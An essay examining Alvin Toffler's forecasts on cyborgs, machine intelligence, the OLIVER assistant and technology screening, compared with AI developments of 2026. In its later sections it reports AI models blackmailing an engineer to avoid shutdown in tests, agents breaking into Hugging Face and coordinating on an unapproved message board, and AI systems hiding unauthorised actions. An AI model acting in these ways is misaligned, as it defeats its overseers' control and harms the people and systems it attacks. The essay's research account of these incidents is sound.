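# Alvin Toffler on computers, machine intelligence and cyborgs in Future Shock, The Third Wave and Powershift

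## Robots and cyborgs in Future Shock (1970)

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist and one of the most widely read writers on the future. After university he worked in factories, reported for the trade-union press and then wrote for the business magazine *Fortune*. In the 1960s IBM, then the dominant computer maker, hired him to write a paper on how computers would affect society and organisations, and through that work he met early researchers in artificial intelligence. He made his name with *Future Shock* (1970), *The Third Wave* (1980) and *Powershift* (1990).

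Toffler's wife, Heidi, worked on all of these books, although only his name appeared on the covers. In *Future Shock*, he credits her with arguing through point after point and editing each chapter, and calls the book "in large measure, her book as well as mine".

"Future shock" is Toffler's name for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes too quickly. He coined it in a magazine article in 1965 and spent the next five years interviewing hundreds of scientists, businessmen, psychiatrists and hippies. Where hard data ran out he relied, without apology, on anecdote and informed opinion, so many of the book's boldest statements about robots and brains come from the people he quotes. In his own forecasts he writes "will" throughout to spare readers "an avalanche of maybes", but he asks that it always be read as "probably" or "in my opinion", and his dates need the same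 caution.

### Technology that feeds on itself

Toffler bases his expectations of machines on the claim that innovation is speeding up. He describes a loop in which someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, the use spreads through society, and the new machines give people further ideas. He cites two studies as evidence that the steps are getting shorter. Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations, including frozen food and integrated circuits, and found that the average time from discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute found that a group of household appliances introduced before 1920, including the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to go from first sale to peak production, while a group from 1939–1959 that included television took eight.

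Toffler also argues that because new machines can be combined with existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially while the number of machines grows only arithmetically. For example, a computer linked to sensors, radio equipment and power sources becomes a single "super-machine" for exploring space.

Knowledge fuels this engine. Europe produced perhaps 1,000 book titles a year before 1500 and 120,000 in 1950. The computer matters both because it combines with other machines and because it analyses and spreads data fast enough to increase the supply of knowledge to every other field. Toffler calls the whole self-reinforcing process the accelerative thrust.

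Toffler's measurements are the weak part of his argument. Counts of book titles and journal pages measure output, and he concedes that the curve of book publishing only "crudely" follows the curve of discovery. The speed at which shoppers adopted the electric frying pan is also weak evidence of how fast scientists will solve hard problems like the many in the chapter on robots and cyborgs.

### Spare parts

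That chapter begins its account of the cyborg with surgery. In January 1967 a transplant specialist told a conference to expect the first human heart transplant within five years, and Christiaan Barnard performed it later that year. Toffler takes this as a sign that even experts underestimate the pace of progress. He then turns to people who already carry machine parts, reporting that more than 13,000 American heart patients have pacemakers and another 10,000 have artificial valves. A footnote describes an early pacemaker wearer who arrived at a hospital hiccupping sixty times a minute because a loose wire was stimulating the diaphragm. A doctor grounded the wire to the plumbing.

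Surgeons at first want a replacement body part that works as well as the original. Once they can make one, Toffler expects them to install parts that work better, and later parts that give people new abilities. He imagines track stars with extra-capacity lungs and sculptors with a neural device that sharpens their sense of texture. He predicts that people will come to see the body as modular, and that replacing parts may add two or three decades to the average life.

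The medical forecasts have held up well. R. M. Kenedi, a bioengineer in Glasgow, thought artificial tissues and organs might be commonplace by 1984, and RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts artificial organs among the forecasts of the 1960s that came true. Toffler's push-button painkiller, a small stimulator attached to the spine, is now an ordinary treatment for chronic pain. But doctors implant devices almost entirely to repair damage, and healthy people who want extra abilities mostly use external devices.

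A man with a plastic aorta is plainly still a man, but Toffler asks what happens to his sense of self as machinery makes up more of his body. His answer depends on the assumption that the brain is the seat of consciousness and that no other part of the body affects the personality very much. If so, a brain without limbs or spinal cord could still be a self, and one could attach artificial senses to it and "call that tangle of wires and plastic a human being". Toffler does not argue for this assumption, and his conclusion does not follow without it.

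### Block's claim and Dreyfus's chess game

Toffler also describes machines taking on human abilities as people take on machine parts. He mentions W. Grey Walter's "tortoises", small robots that behaved as though they had been conditioned, and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a distant ancestor of today's neural networks that could learn and even generalise. He relies mainly on an interview with H. D. Block, an applied mathematician at Cornell, who held that if you can define a task and a human can do it, a machine can do it too, "at least in theory". Block added that machines can also do some things that people cannot. Toffler concludes that intelligence and creativity "are not a human monopoly". This goes further than Block, who spoke only of what is possible in principle, and only of tasks that someone can define.

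Chess is such a task because its rules determine who has won. Block's claim does not cover tasks for which nobody can say exactly what would count as success.

Toffler has no patience with people who doubted all this, such as Hubert Dreyfus, "a former RAND Corporation computer specialist". Toffler says Dreyfus wrote a scornful paper declaring that "No chess program can play even amateur chess", and appeared to mean that none ever would. In Toffler's account, less than two years later Richard Greenblatt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a chess program, challenged Dreyfus to play it and watched the computer "annihilate" him while AI researchers cheered.

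Dreyfus was in fact a philosopher. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that he had spent three months at RAND, a Californian research institute, in the summer of 1964. Toffler quoted a sentence from the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), but cut the beginning and end. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, "and the world championship is only two years away." He was describing the state of the art in 1965 and mocking Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Programs still played badly, and one had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Dreyfus protested in 1972 that Toffler had distorted the sentence.

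Toffler had some basis for what he wrote, however. As Martin and Williams show, Dreyfus granted that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, including chess, but he listed chess among the "uncomputable games" for practical reasons. No machine can work through every line of play, since there are at least 10^120 possible games. It would have to discard most moves by rules of thumb, and expert players cannot write down how they know when to break such rules. A reader could fairly take that as pessimism about computers ever playing well.

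Dreyfus certainly lost the game. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur, so his defeat showed little more than that programs had improved since 1965. The cheering is easy to believe, since Papert's furious memo from inside the MIT laboratory, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), has a section on chess headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert also had a better argument than the match. He complained that Dreyfus treated the question as yes or no and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

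IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It combined enormous searches with a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, which let it use expert judgement without anyone having to write that judgement down as rules. Martin and Williams point out that Dreyfus had not considered this method.

Another of Dreyfus's arguments bears more directly on Toffler's cyborgs than anything about chess. He came to believe that a machine would need a body to be at home in the world, and so to use ordinary language and recognise complex patterns. If he was right about human intelligence too, Toffler's bodiless brain would struggle to do these things. Language models learned to write fluently without bodies, which is evidence against his claim about machines but leaves open what would happen to a person.

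### The clerk behind the counter

The robots that most impressed visitors in 1970 were at Disneyland, where technicians had built computer-controlled figures that grimaced, played music, fired pistols and chased girls. People shrieked at them as if they were alive. Toffler sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build humanoids that behave so much like people that only elaborate tests could reveal the difference. Airline passengers would then have to wonder whether the smiling clerk at the reservation desk was a pretty girl or a robot, and Toffler thinks she would probably be both.

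Machines reached this point in conversation well before they did in body. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted by text with a human and a program at the same time, then guessed which was which. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular persona. The humanoid robots on sale that year would not have passed for human. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid in a knitted suit, and planned for human operators to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned.

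In a footnote, Toffler reports Block's speculation that sexual relationships between people and machines may not be far off. Block observed that men already grow attached to the machines they use, and said we will have to consider the ethics of how we treat "these mechanical objects of our affection and passion". Toffler calls the problem half amusing and half serious.

Block was right that people would become attached to machines, and they have done so even with software that has no physical body. He worried about the ethics of how people treat machines, whereas the cases that have reached the courts concern what machines do to people. Character.AI let users talk with invented characters, who became companions for some users. Parents sued the company over the deaths of children who had used the service, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under eighteen from open-ended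 chats with the characters.

### Brains and computers

The term "man-machine symbiosis" already had a modest meaning when Toffler took it up: a working partnership in which human and machine depend on each other, without any surgery. In his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used it for people and computers "working together in intimate association", each doing what it does best. He expected this partnership to produce the main intellectual advances for a fairly long time before machines came to do the thinking alone.

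Toffler then turns to machines connected to the body. Russian and American scientists had placed detectors at the nerve ends of amputated limbs, amplified the signals and used them to drive an artificial arm or leg, which responded as automatically as one's own. Space engineers were discussing capsules that would manage an astronaut's food, waste and sleep. In Cleveland, the neurosurgeon Robert White and his team removed a rhesus monkey's brain and connected its carotid arteries to a second monkey, whose blood kept the brain alive for five hours. White had kept other brains alive for days with machinery, and he told the journalist Oriana Fallaci that surgeons could do the same with Einstein's brain and make it "function normally".

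The experiment supports much less than that. White's team could record activity in the isolated brain. His colleague Leo Massopust suspected that the brain might think faster without its senses, but admitted that he did not know what kind of thinking this would be, and supposed that the brain could not develop further without new experience. Toffler presents the experiment as a step towards joining brains and computers. Shortly before, he suggests that the supercomputers of the future may contain "massed human brains". He was right to hedge this sentence with two uses of "may", since the supercomputers of 2026 run on silicon chips.

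Toffler reports that R. M. Page, director of the Naval Research Laboratory, had discussed a system that would automatically feed human thoughts into a computer's storage as the basis for the machine's decisions. He adds that participants in a RAND study were asked when "this development" might occur. Their answers ranged from 1990 to "never", with a median of 2020.

In RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked their experts about a symbiosis that would enable man to "extend his intelligence by direct electromechanical interaction between his brain and a computing machine". In that item a person uses a computer to think better, whereas in Page's system a computer uses a person's thoughts to make decisions. The item also doesn't mention a brain without a body, the form of link-up Toffler has just described.

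Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's replies and then answer again. For each event they sought the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of having happened, and the figure of 2020 is the median of those years. Toffler presents the quartiles as the full range, but about a quarter of the panel chose 1990 or earlier, and about a quarter said never. A panel returned between fourteen and fifteen questionnaires a round on average, so the date is based on few opinions. A separate panel on automation gave the same item a median of 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. Toffler leaves this out, although the earlier date would have helped his case. Gordon and Helmer claimed no reliability for any of these dates, and they listed the idea of an actual symbiosis among the answers that had surprised them.

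By 2020, a few research patients had electrical links between their brains and computers, and the technology has improved quickly since. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of the nerve disease ALS. The system turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 per cent accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, and by September 2025 twelve people had received one, all with severe paralysis. These trials continue the work on artificial limbs that Toffler described, but now the signal comes from the brain. They restore speech or control of a cursor, and do not test whether an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent, as the RAND experts had in mind.

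Towards the end of the chapter, Toffler allows that some of these advances will never arrive. He writes that this does not matter because others, "perhaps even more unsettling", will come in their place, but no outcome could count against such a forecast. He then makes a more useful admission: "We have scarcely touched on the computer revolution". The chapter does spend pages on transplants, wired astronauts and isolated brains, and only a few paragraphs on machines that learn. His most specific idea of what a computer might do for an ordinary person, an adviser called OLIVER, comes ten chapters later, in a discussion of how a society should choose its technologies.

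## OLIVER and the screening of new technology in Future Shock

OLIVER stands for On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder. In chapter 19, "Taming Technology", Toffler writes that computer experts were trying to build it to help people with too many decisions to make. In its simplest form, it would be a personal computer that stored which of its owner's friends drink Manhattans and which drink martinis, tracked the traffic and the stock market, paid the rent and ordered razor blades. It could also remind him of his wife's birthday or automatically send her flowers.

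As information systems spread, Toffler expects OLIVER to answer almost any question its owner asks by drawing on "a worldwide pool of data" held by libraries, hospitals, shops, banks, universities and government agencies. He reports that some computer scientists look well beyond this. In theory, an OLIVER could infer its owner's values from his words and choices, revise its conclusions as his values change, and take larger and larger decisions for him. It could predict whether he would vote for a candidate, give to a charity or accept a dinner invitation. OLIVERs could also hold a committee meeting without their owners. Toffler also imagines pin-sized OLIVERs in the brains of babies, but he labels this last idea science fiction.

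### What Toffler added

The idea came from Oliver Selfridge, an early AI researcher, and the acronym honours him. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) described it two years before *Future Shock*. Licklider was a psychologist who had written about man-computer symbiosis, and Robert Taylor ran the Pentagon office that was planning the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Their OLIVER was a set of programs and data in the network. It would take notes on what you read and bought, learn from working for you, and store your "value structure", including whose requests mattered most to you. It would also apply your rules about who could open which files, and your employer's rules about confidential information.

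So Licklider and Taylor had already outlined the idea that OLIVER could infer its owner's values. But they wanted it to handle "many minor matters" and leave people free to talk to each other, whereas Toffler's version makes major decisions and can take its owner's place in the conversation. He credits these extensions to unnamed computer scientists, so they may not be his own. He leaves out their rules about who may see what information, although his OLIVER would hold far more intimate information.

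Toffler also writes that experimenters had already held some "computer-mediated" conferences "of this type", but he gives no source. At the meeting that Licklider and Taylor describe, organised by Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, the participants did the thinking themselves instead of leaving it to OLIVERs. They sat in one room around six television monitors, steered a shared pointer with mice and called up their own files on the screens when they spoke. They got through perhaps a week's work in two days. Licklider and Taylor also give a reason to doubt that OLIVERs would serve absent owners well. They held that people communicate when they change the models in each other's heads. A program that could predict its owner's first reaction to a proposal might not predict how he would react after an hour's argument.

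### The dinner invitation

Suppose a man has turned down his brother's last five dinner invitations, each time blaming work. An OLIVER that had learned from his choices would predict that he will refuse the sixth, and would decline it for him. The prediction may well be correct, but he could have refused for several reasons. He may dislike his brother, he may really have been busy, or he may be ashamed of an old quarrel and wish he could bring himself to go. If he is ashamed, he would be sorry to learn that OLIVER had declined, even though he would have done the same.

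The mistake also reinforces itself. If OLIVER counts the sixth refusal as one more of the owner's choices, it will treat a decision he never made as further evidence that he does not want to see his brother. OLIVER could ask him first, but each question would leave him with a decision that OLIVER was supposed to make for him.

The OLIVER enthusiast whom Toffler quotes, a psychologist trained in computing, saw no problem with this. "If you are an impolite boor, OLIVER will know and act accordingly," he said, and if you cheat on your wife, OLIVER will help. He wanted a faithful copy of the owner's conduct, faults included. Licklider had been more careful in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, where people set the goals and criteria and judge the results, whereas the advanced OLIVER takes over the criteria as well.

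### OLIVERs in 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools, can now do most of the tasks Toffler gave the simple OLIVER. They have also quickly become better at whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which means it still failed on most projects. The projects also come with a client's brief, whereas the advanced OLIVER would have to write the brief itself.

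*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated something close to a meeting of OLIVERs. In one of its four settings, each user in a group of four, eight or sixteen sent an agent to arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent working for the whole group honoured that request about twice as often as a team with one agent per user.

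In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request reached that agent's working context before it placed the order or booking in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. Agents also undid each other's work. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. In more than half of the runs with Anthropic's Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. However, Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, did the judging, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones.

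The users had told these agents what they wanted, so making the agents better at inferring people's values would not have fixed the problem. A rule on the shared platform that blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages did help. With that rule, the agents honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of previously failed runs with Claude Opus 5, against 45.5 per cent when the researchers simply ran them again. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent clearer instructions about booking urgent patients, and the teams then did better than the single agent. Separate OLIVERs can work, then, but someone has to write the rules for how they coordinate.

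### Did Toffler miss the personal computer?

The game designer Chris Crawford thinks Toffler missed the most important technologies of the next half-century. In a 2025 blog post, written while he was still reading the book, Crawford complains that Toffler "really blew it" in chapter 9, which forecasts undersea mining, weather control and humanoid robots. He also complains that Toffler failed to anticipate personal computers or the internet.

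This charge is wrong about the book as a whole. Ten chapters later, Toffler uses the words "personal computer" and connects the machine to a worldwide pool of data. He understood clearly that it would serve one person and look things up for him, but he was vaguer about what kind of object it would be. Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER was part of a network that people reached from a console, and nothing in Toffler's passage suggests a cheap machine that millions of families would buy. He asks whether we want "a world peopled with OLIVERs", and on what terms, without predicting that OLIVER will spread.

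Crawford's claim about chapter 9 itself is better supported. Toffler gave a whole section to mining and farming the sea, but discussed the household computer in only a few paragraphs near the end of the book, to illustrate a different point.

### A machinery for screening machines

In Future Shock, Toffler used OLIVER as an example of a technology that society should adopt only by deliberate choice. He thought nobody was making such choices, and he called it the "horrifying truth" that much technology has nobody in charge of it. Western companies, he argued, adopted whatever was profitable, communist governments adopted whatever added to growth and national power, and both ignored all but the most obvious consequences.

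Toffler wanted more technology, chosen selectively. Only "romantic fools" talk of returning to a state of nature, he wrote, and turning back would condemn billions of people to permanent misery just as they had a chance of escaping it. He proposed four questions to ask of any major innovation before its release.

The first of Toffler's four questions about a new technology is what physical side effects it will have, including distant and delayed ones, such as those of DDT, which appeared only after years of use. The second is how it will affect society and culture. Observers credited the transistor radio with helping to revive Arab nationalism, an effect nobody had intended. The third is how it will change what people value. Toffler proposed a new profession of "value impact forecasters" to answer this, though he admitted that the science behind it was primitive. The fourth is whether it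 will help people control later advances or speed up processes that nobody controls. He thought almost nobody had investigated this question, and he considered it crucial because he blamed future shock on the pace of change as a whole.

Toffler does not apply his own test to OLIVER, and the fourth question would have been awkward. People who can hand over their decisions can cope with more of them, so OLIVER, which was meant to relieve the overload, would also remove one of the things that slow change.

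Toffler proposed several ways to screen new technology. A technology ombudsman would investigate complaints, publicise misconduct and, where necessary, sue for damages. Companies would employ staff to study the consequences of their products, and the law might require some companies to test an innovation in a pilot area and publish a report on its effects before selling it everywhere. Companies might also pay premiums into a "technological insurance pool" to cover harm. For the most disruptive innovations, an appraisal agency could ask for restraining legislation or obtain an injunction to delay them until the public had discussed the matter.

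Toffler preferred that industry regulate itself where that worked, but added that it often did not. He also assured scientists that controls need not restrict their research: "What is at issue is not discovery but diffusion, not invention but application."

### The office that Congress built and closed

Toffler backed only one agency by name, a Technology Assessment Board that Congressman Emilio Daddario had already proposed. He thought its form was debatable but the need for it was "beyond dispute". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and Daddario became its first director. In *From future shock to social foresight*, the Australian futurist Richard Slaughter sees Toffler's chapter as one of the OTA's starting points, but concedes that this is a generous reading. Since Daddario's proposal came first, Toffler deserves credit for spreading the idea rather than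 originating it.

The OTA was much weaker than the body Toffler had described. It wrote reports for congressional committees and could not delay a product or take a company to court. It closed in 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its money. The Speaker of the House was Newt Gingrich, one of Toffler's most prominent admirers. Slaughter blames Ronald Reagan for the closure, but Reagan had left office six years earlier.

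### The bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026 that would apply much of Toffler's scheme to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models. Each would also let the government block dangerous models, whereas Toffler's agency would have had to persuade a legislature or a judge to block a technology.

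Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version that required developers to document their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. These duties resemble Toffler's company reports, and the states have acted on them first. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

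Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or how much goes into developing it. Hashim and colleagues point out that such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait.

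Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants to limit the speed of AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Toffler's fourth question has become a practical proposal half a century after he complained that hardly anyone had asked it.

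### When the risk comes before the release

Toffler's distinction between research and diffusion works for a product like detergent. A new detergent pollutes no rivers while it is still in the laboratory, so a regulator who acts before it goes on sale has acted in time. An AI model can do harm before it is released. Its developer may train it badly, run it on the company's own computers and use it to write its successor's code before any customer has seen it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a rule about public release would not have prevented this.

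A coalition letter to the Senate from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) therefore asks for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. The SAFE draft requires the same. Amodei thinks part of the danger arises even earlier. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

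Controlling diffusion alone is therefore not enough for frontier AI. Toffler suggests that an intervention in nature should not go ahead if it is too big and sudden for anyone to monitor and correct its effects. He meant this principle for large projects like dams, but it would fill the gap if applied to training runs. It would then restrict invention itself, which would break Toffler's promise to leave research alone.

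### Who would make them do it?

Slaughter mainly objects that Toffler blames "technology" and "change" as if they were natural forces. In his view, Toffler overlooks the organisations that develop, market and profit from new machines, and leaves shocked individuals to cope. Because Toffler did not account for those interests, he could not challenge them, and "vastly more powerful forces" outstripped his well-meant suggestions.

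The first half of this is unfair to chapter 19. Toffler says that profit and national power decide which inventions spread. He points out that private companies chose to sell detergents while taxpayers paid to clean the water, and he warns against leaving such decisions to businessmen. The damage suits and injunctions he proposes are aimed at firms. Slaughter himself grants that environmental impact statements, a close relative of Toffler's screen, became common practice. They owe Toffler little, since the American law that required them took effect months before his book came out, but they show that screening can survive powerful opponents. Citizens could enforce that law in court, whereas the OTA depended on Congress to renew its budget.

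But Slaughter is right about the politics. Toffler never explains why the companies and governments that benefit from the existing system would let anyone build a new one, or who would defend it afterwards. The same problem arises with AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

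## Computers in everyday objects in The Third Wave (1980)

*Future Shock* has only a few paragraphs on the personal computer, but computers are close to the centre of Toffler's argument in *The Third Wave*, published ten years later. The book divides history into three waves of change. Farming brought the first, industry brought the second, and computers and information are bringing the third. In Toffler's account, every civilisation also has an "info-sphere", which is all the channels through which it produces, stores and passes on information. In an industrial society these are mainly the post, the telephone and the mass media. Chapter 14, "The Intelligent Environment", is about what computers will add to them.

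Toffler starts with film-makers and cartoonists, who pictured the computer of the future as a single all-powerful brain. He thinks this image is out of date, though real computers resembled it for a while. Harvey Poppel, a management consultant, calls the years from 1965 to 1977 the era of the large central computer, which sat in a bombproof basement with a staff of "super-technocrats". Then computers became small and cheap. Branch factories, laboratories and sales offices each wanted their own, and some companies lost track of how many they had. American spending on "distributed data processing" was $300 million in 1977, and a market research firm expected it to reach $3 billion by 1982.

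Computers were also spreading into homes. In five years the number of home computers had grown from negligible to an estimated 300,000, before IBM had begun its sales drive. Their owners could subscribe to The Source, a service that offered news, share prices, school lessons, travel bookings and private messages. Toffler noticed that it could also support "electronic communities", such as a dozen photographers in a dozen cities who talk about lenses and look up the conversation months later. He also saw microprocessors going into cars, washing machines, sewing machines and scales. He was right about nearly all of this, and he saw the social uses of a computer network when very few people had used one.

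### Fred the House

One of Toffler's examples comes from Alan Hald, a distributor of microcomputers. Hald imagines a house named Fred that phones its owner at work. While monitoring the morning news for reports of burglaries, Fred picked up a warning of heavy rain, checked its roof and found a potential leak. It then phoned Slim, a ranch-style house down the block, because the two often share data and both have a good way to find household services. The owner approves the repairs and Fred calls the roofer.

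Toffler finds this funny, but thinks it "spookily catches the feel" of life in such surroundings. Unlike the most advanced OLIVER, Fred leaves the decision to its owner. But the owner's approval may not be much of a check. He gives it because he has "learned to trust Fred's judgment", and from his office he can't see the roof or what passed between Fred and Slim.

Houses like Fred were slow to arrive. *Whatever Happened to the Information Revolution in the Workplace?*, a 1992 essay in Elon University's archive of old predictions, reported that a succession of automated "homes of the future" had "left consumers cold". Most of Fred's parts are now sold separately, including leak sensors and talking speakers, and an AI agent can look for a roofer, but houses still do not call each other for advice.

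### If someone pulls the plug

Fred leads Toffler to several "chilling" questions. Will machines take over? Could intelligent machines, once linked in networks, exceed people's ability to understand and control them? Will Big Brother listen in through toasters and television sets? Will human minds atrophy as their surroundings get smarter? If someone pulls the plug, will people still have the basic skills to survive? Toffler mostly replies with more questions. He writes that the verdict is not in, but he thinks it naive to assume people are bound to lose.

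Toffler responds to fears of Big Brother by arguing that dispersing intelligence among many devices might weaken a totalitarian state. A government would find it harder to watch every toaster than one central computer, especially when users can reach each other without going through the centre. He also hopes that citizens will outwit their governments, like the hero of John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, who sabotages an attempt at thought control through the computer network.

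This overlooks the fact that a device in a living room can send data to a company's headquarters. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle charges that it had collected viewing data from 11 million sets without their owners' knowledge. The sets sent the data automatically, so nobody had to watch each one. Vizio is a business, but governments can buy or demand the data that businesses collect.

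Toffler does not say what would happen if someone pulled the plug. Here too, spreading computers across many places protects people less than one might expect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. They were in separate airports, hospitals and banks, but all received updates from CrowdStrike.

Dispersal may make things worse when machines are linked, because a network with no centre is hard for anyone to follow, even if it is also hard for a tyrant to control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated for days on a shared message board that nobody had approved.

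### Robbie's rule

Toffler's weakest reply is to the fear that machines will take over. He asks whether people can't program them, like Robbie in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, "never to harm a human". Robbie is a robot nursemaid, and Asimov's First Law forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction.

Asimov wrote a book of stories about how that law goes wrong. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that manage the world economy obey the law by quietly taking control, because they conclude that this will cause humanity the least harm. Toffler's own example therefore counts against him, because a programmer cannot simply define "harm" for a machine.

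Developers train a language model on examples and documents rather than writing a First Law into its code, and they then have to find out what it has learned. Asimov did not have this difficulty. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such a failure at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, older versions of the company's model Claude sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They had learned good conduct almost entirely from chat conversations, and it had not carried over to situations where they could act by using software tools.

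Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked best, reducing the rate to about zero with far less data. That model also did better on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test could produce a good test score without improving the results of separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test might believe the problem was gone.

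Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction was partly to blame. A model in a dramatic situation may treat it as the start of a story and behave as AIs in stories usually do. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had another name. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs helped, and a large set of such stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Toffler looked to science fiction for reassurance about machines. He was half right, since stories do influence the models, but the models were also trained on less reassuring stories.

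Other work also suggests that good behaviour can be taught, but not by a rule alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave two models the same alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave. The models came out with different values because they had earlier read different documents about how they were meant to behave. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents design fixes for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes carried over to a new test, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults.

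*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about the general case. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have already launched cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. So the answer to Toffler's question in 2026 is that developers can make harm rarer, sometimes much rarer, but cannot yet program AI systems never to cause it.

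Controls like those Toffler proposed in 1970 reappear in Chapter 12 of *The Third Wave*, in a sympathetic section on "techno-rebels", people who oppose nuclear power or demand limits on genetic research without being against technology as such. They want new technologies screened for harm in advance and the dangerous ones redesigned or blocked, and they want more people than the usual experts and businessmen to have a say. Toffler had called for similar screening himself, but he now presents it as the programme of a movement, concerned mainly with the natural environment. He doesn't apply it to computers, and he proposes no agency, test or delay in the chapter on whether machines will take over.

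### Smarter surroundings, smarter people?

Toffler most wanted computers to help people think. He notes that even the best minds struggle to reason consciously about more than a few causes at once. When asked why a city is decaying, a housing expert blames old buildings, a transport expert blames the lack of trains, and an economist blames taxes. They all agree that the causes are connected, but nobody can hold the connections in mind. Toffler borrows the term "weave problems" for these. A computer could search the data for patterns, suggest unnoticed relationships and trace the consequences of alternative decisions.

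He adds that someone must first give the computer "a set of assumptions or a model". If the housing expert builds the model, the answer may turn out to be housing. People still argue about urban decay, but climate scientists and epidemiologists now use computers much as Toffler hoped, and their disagreements are often about what to put into the model.

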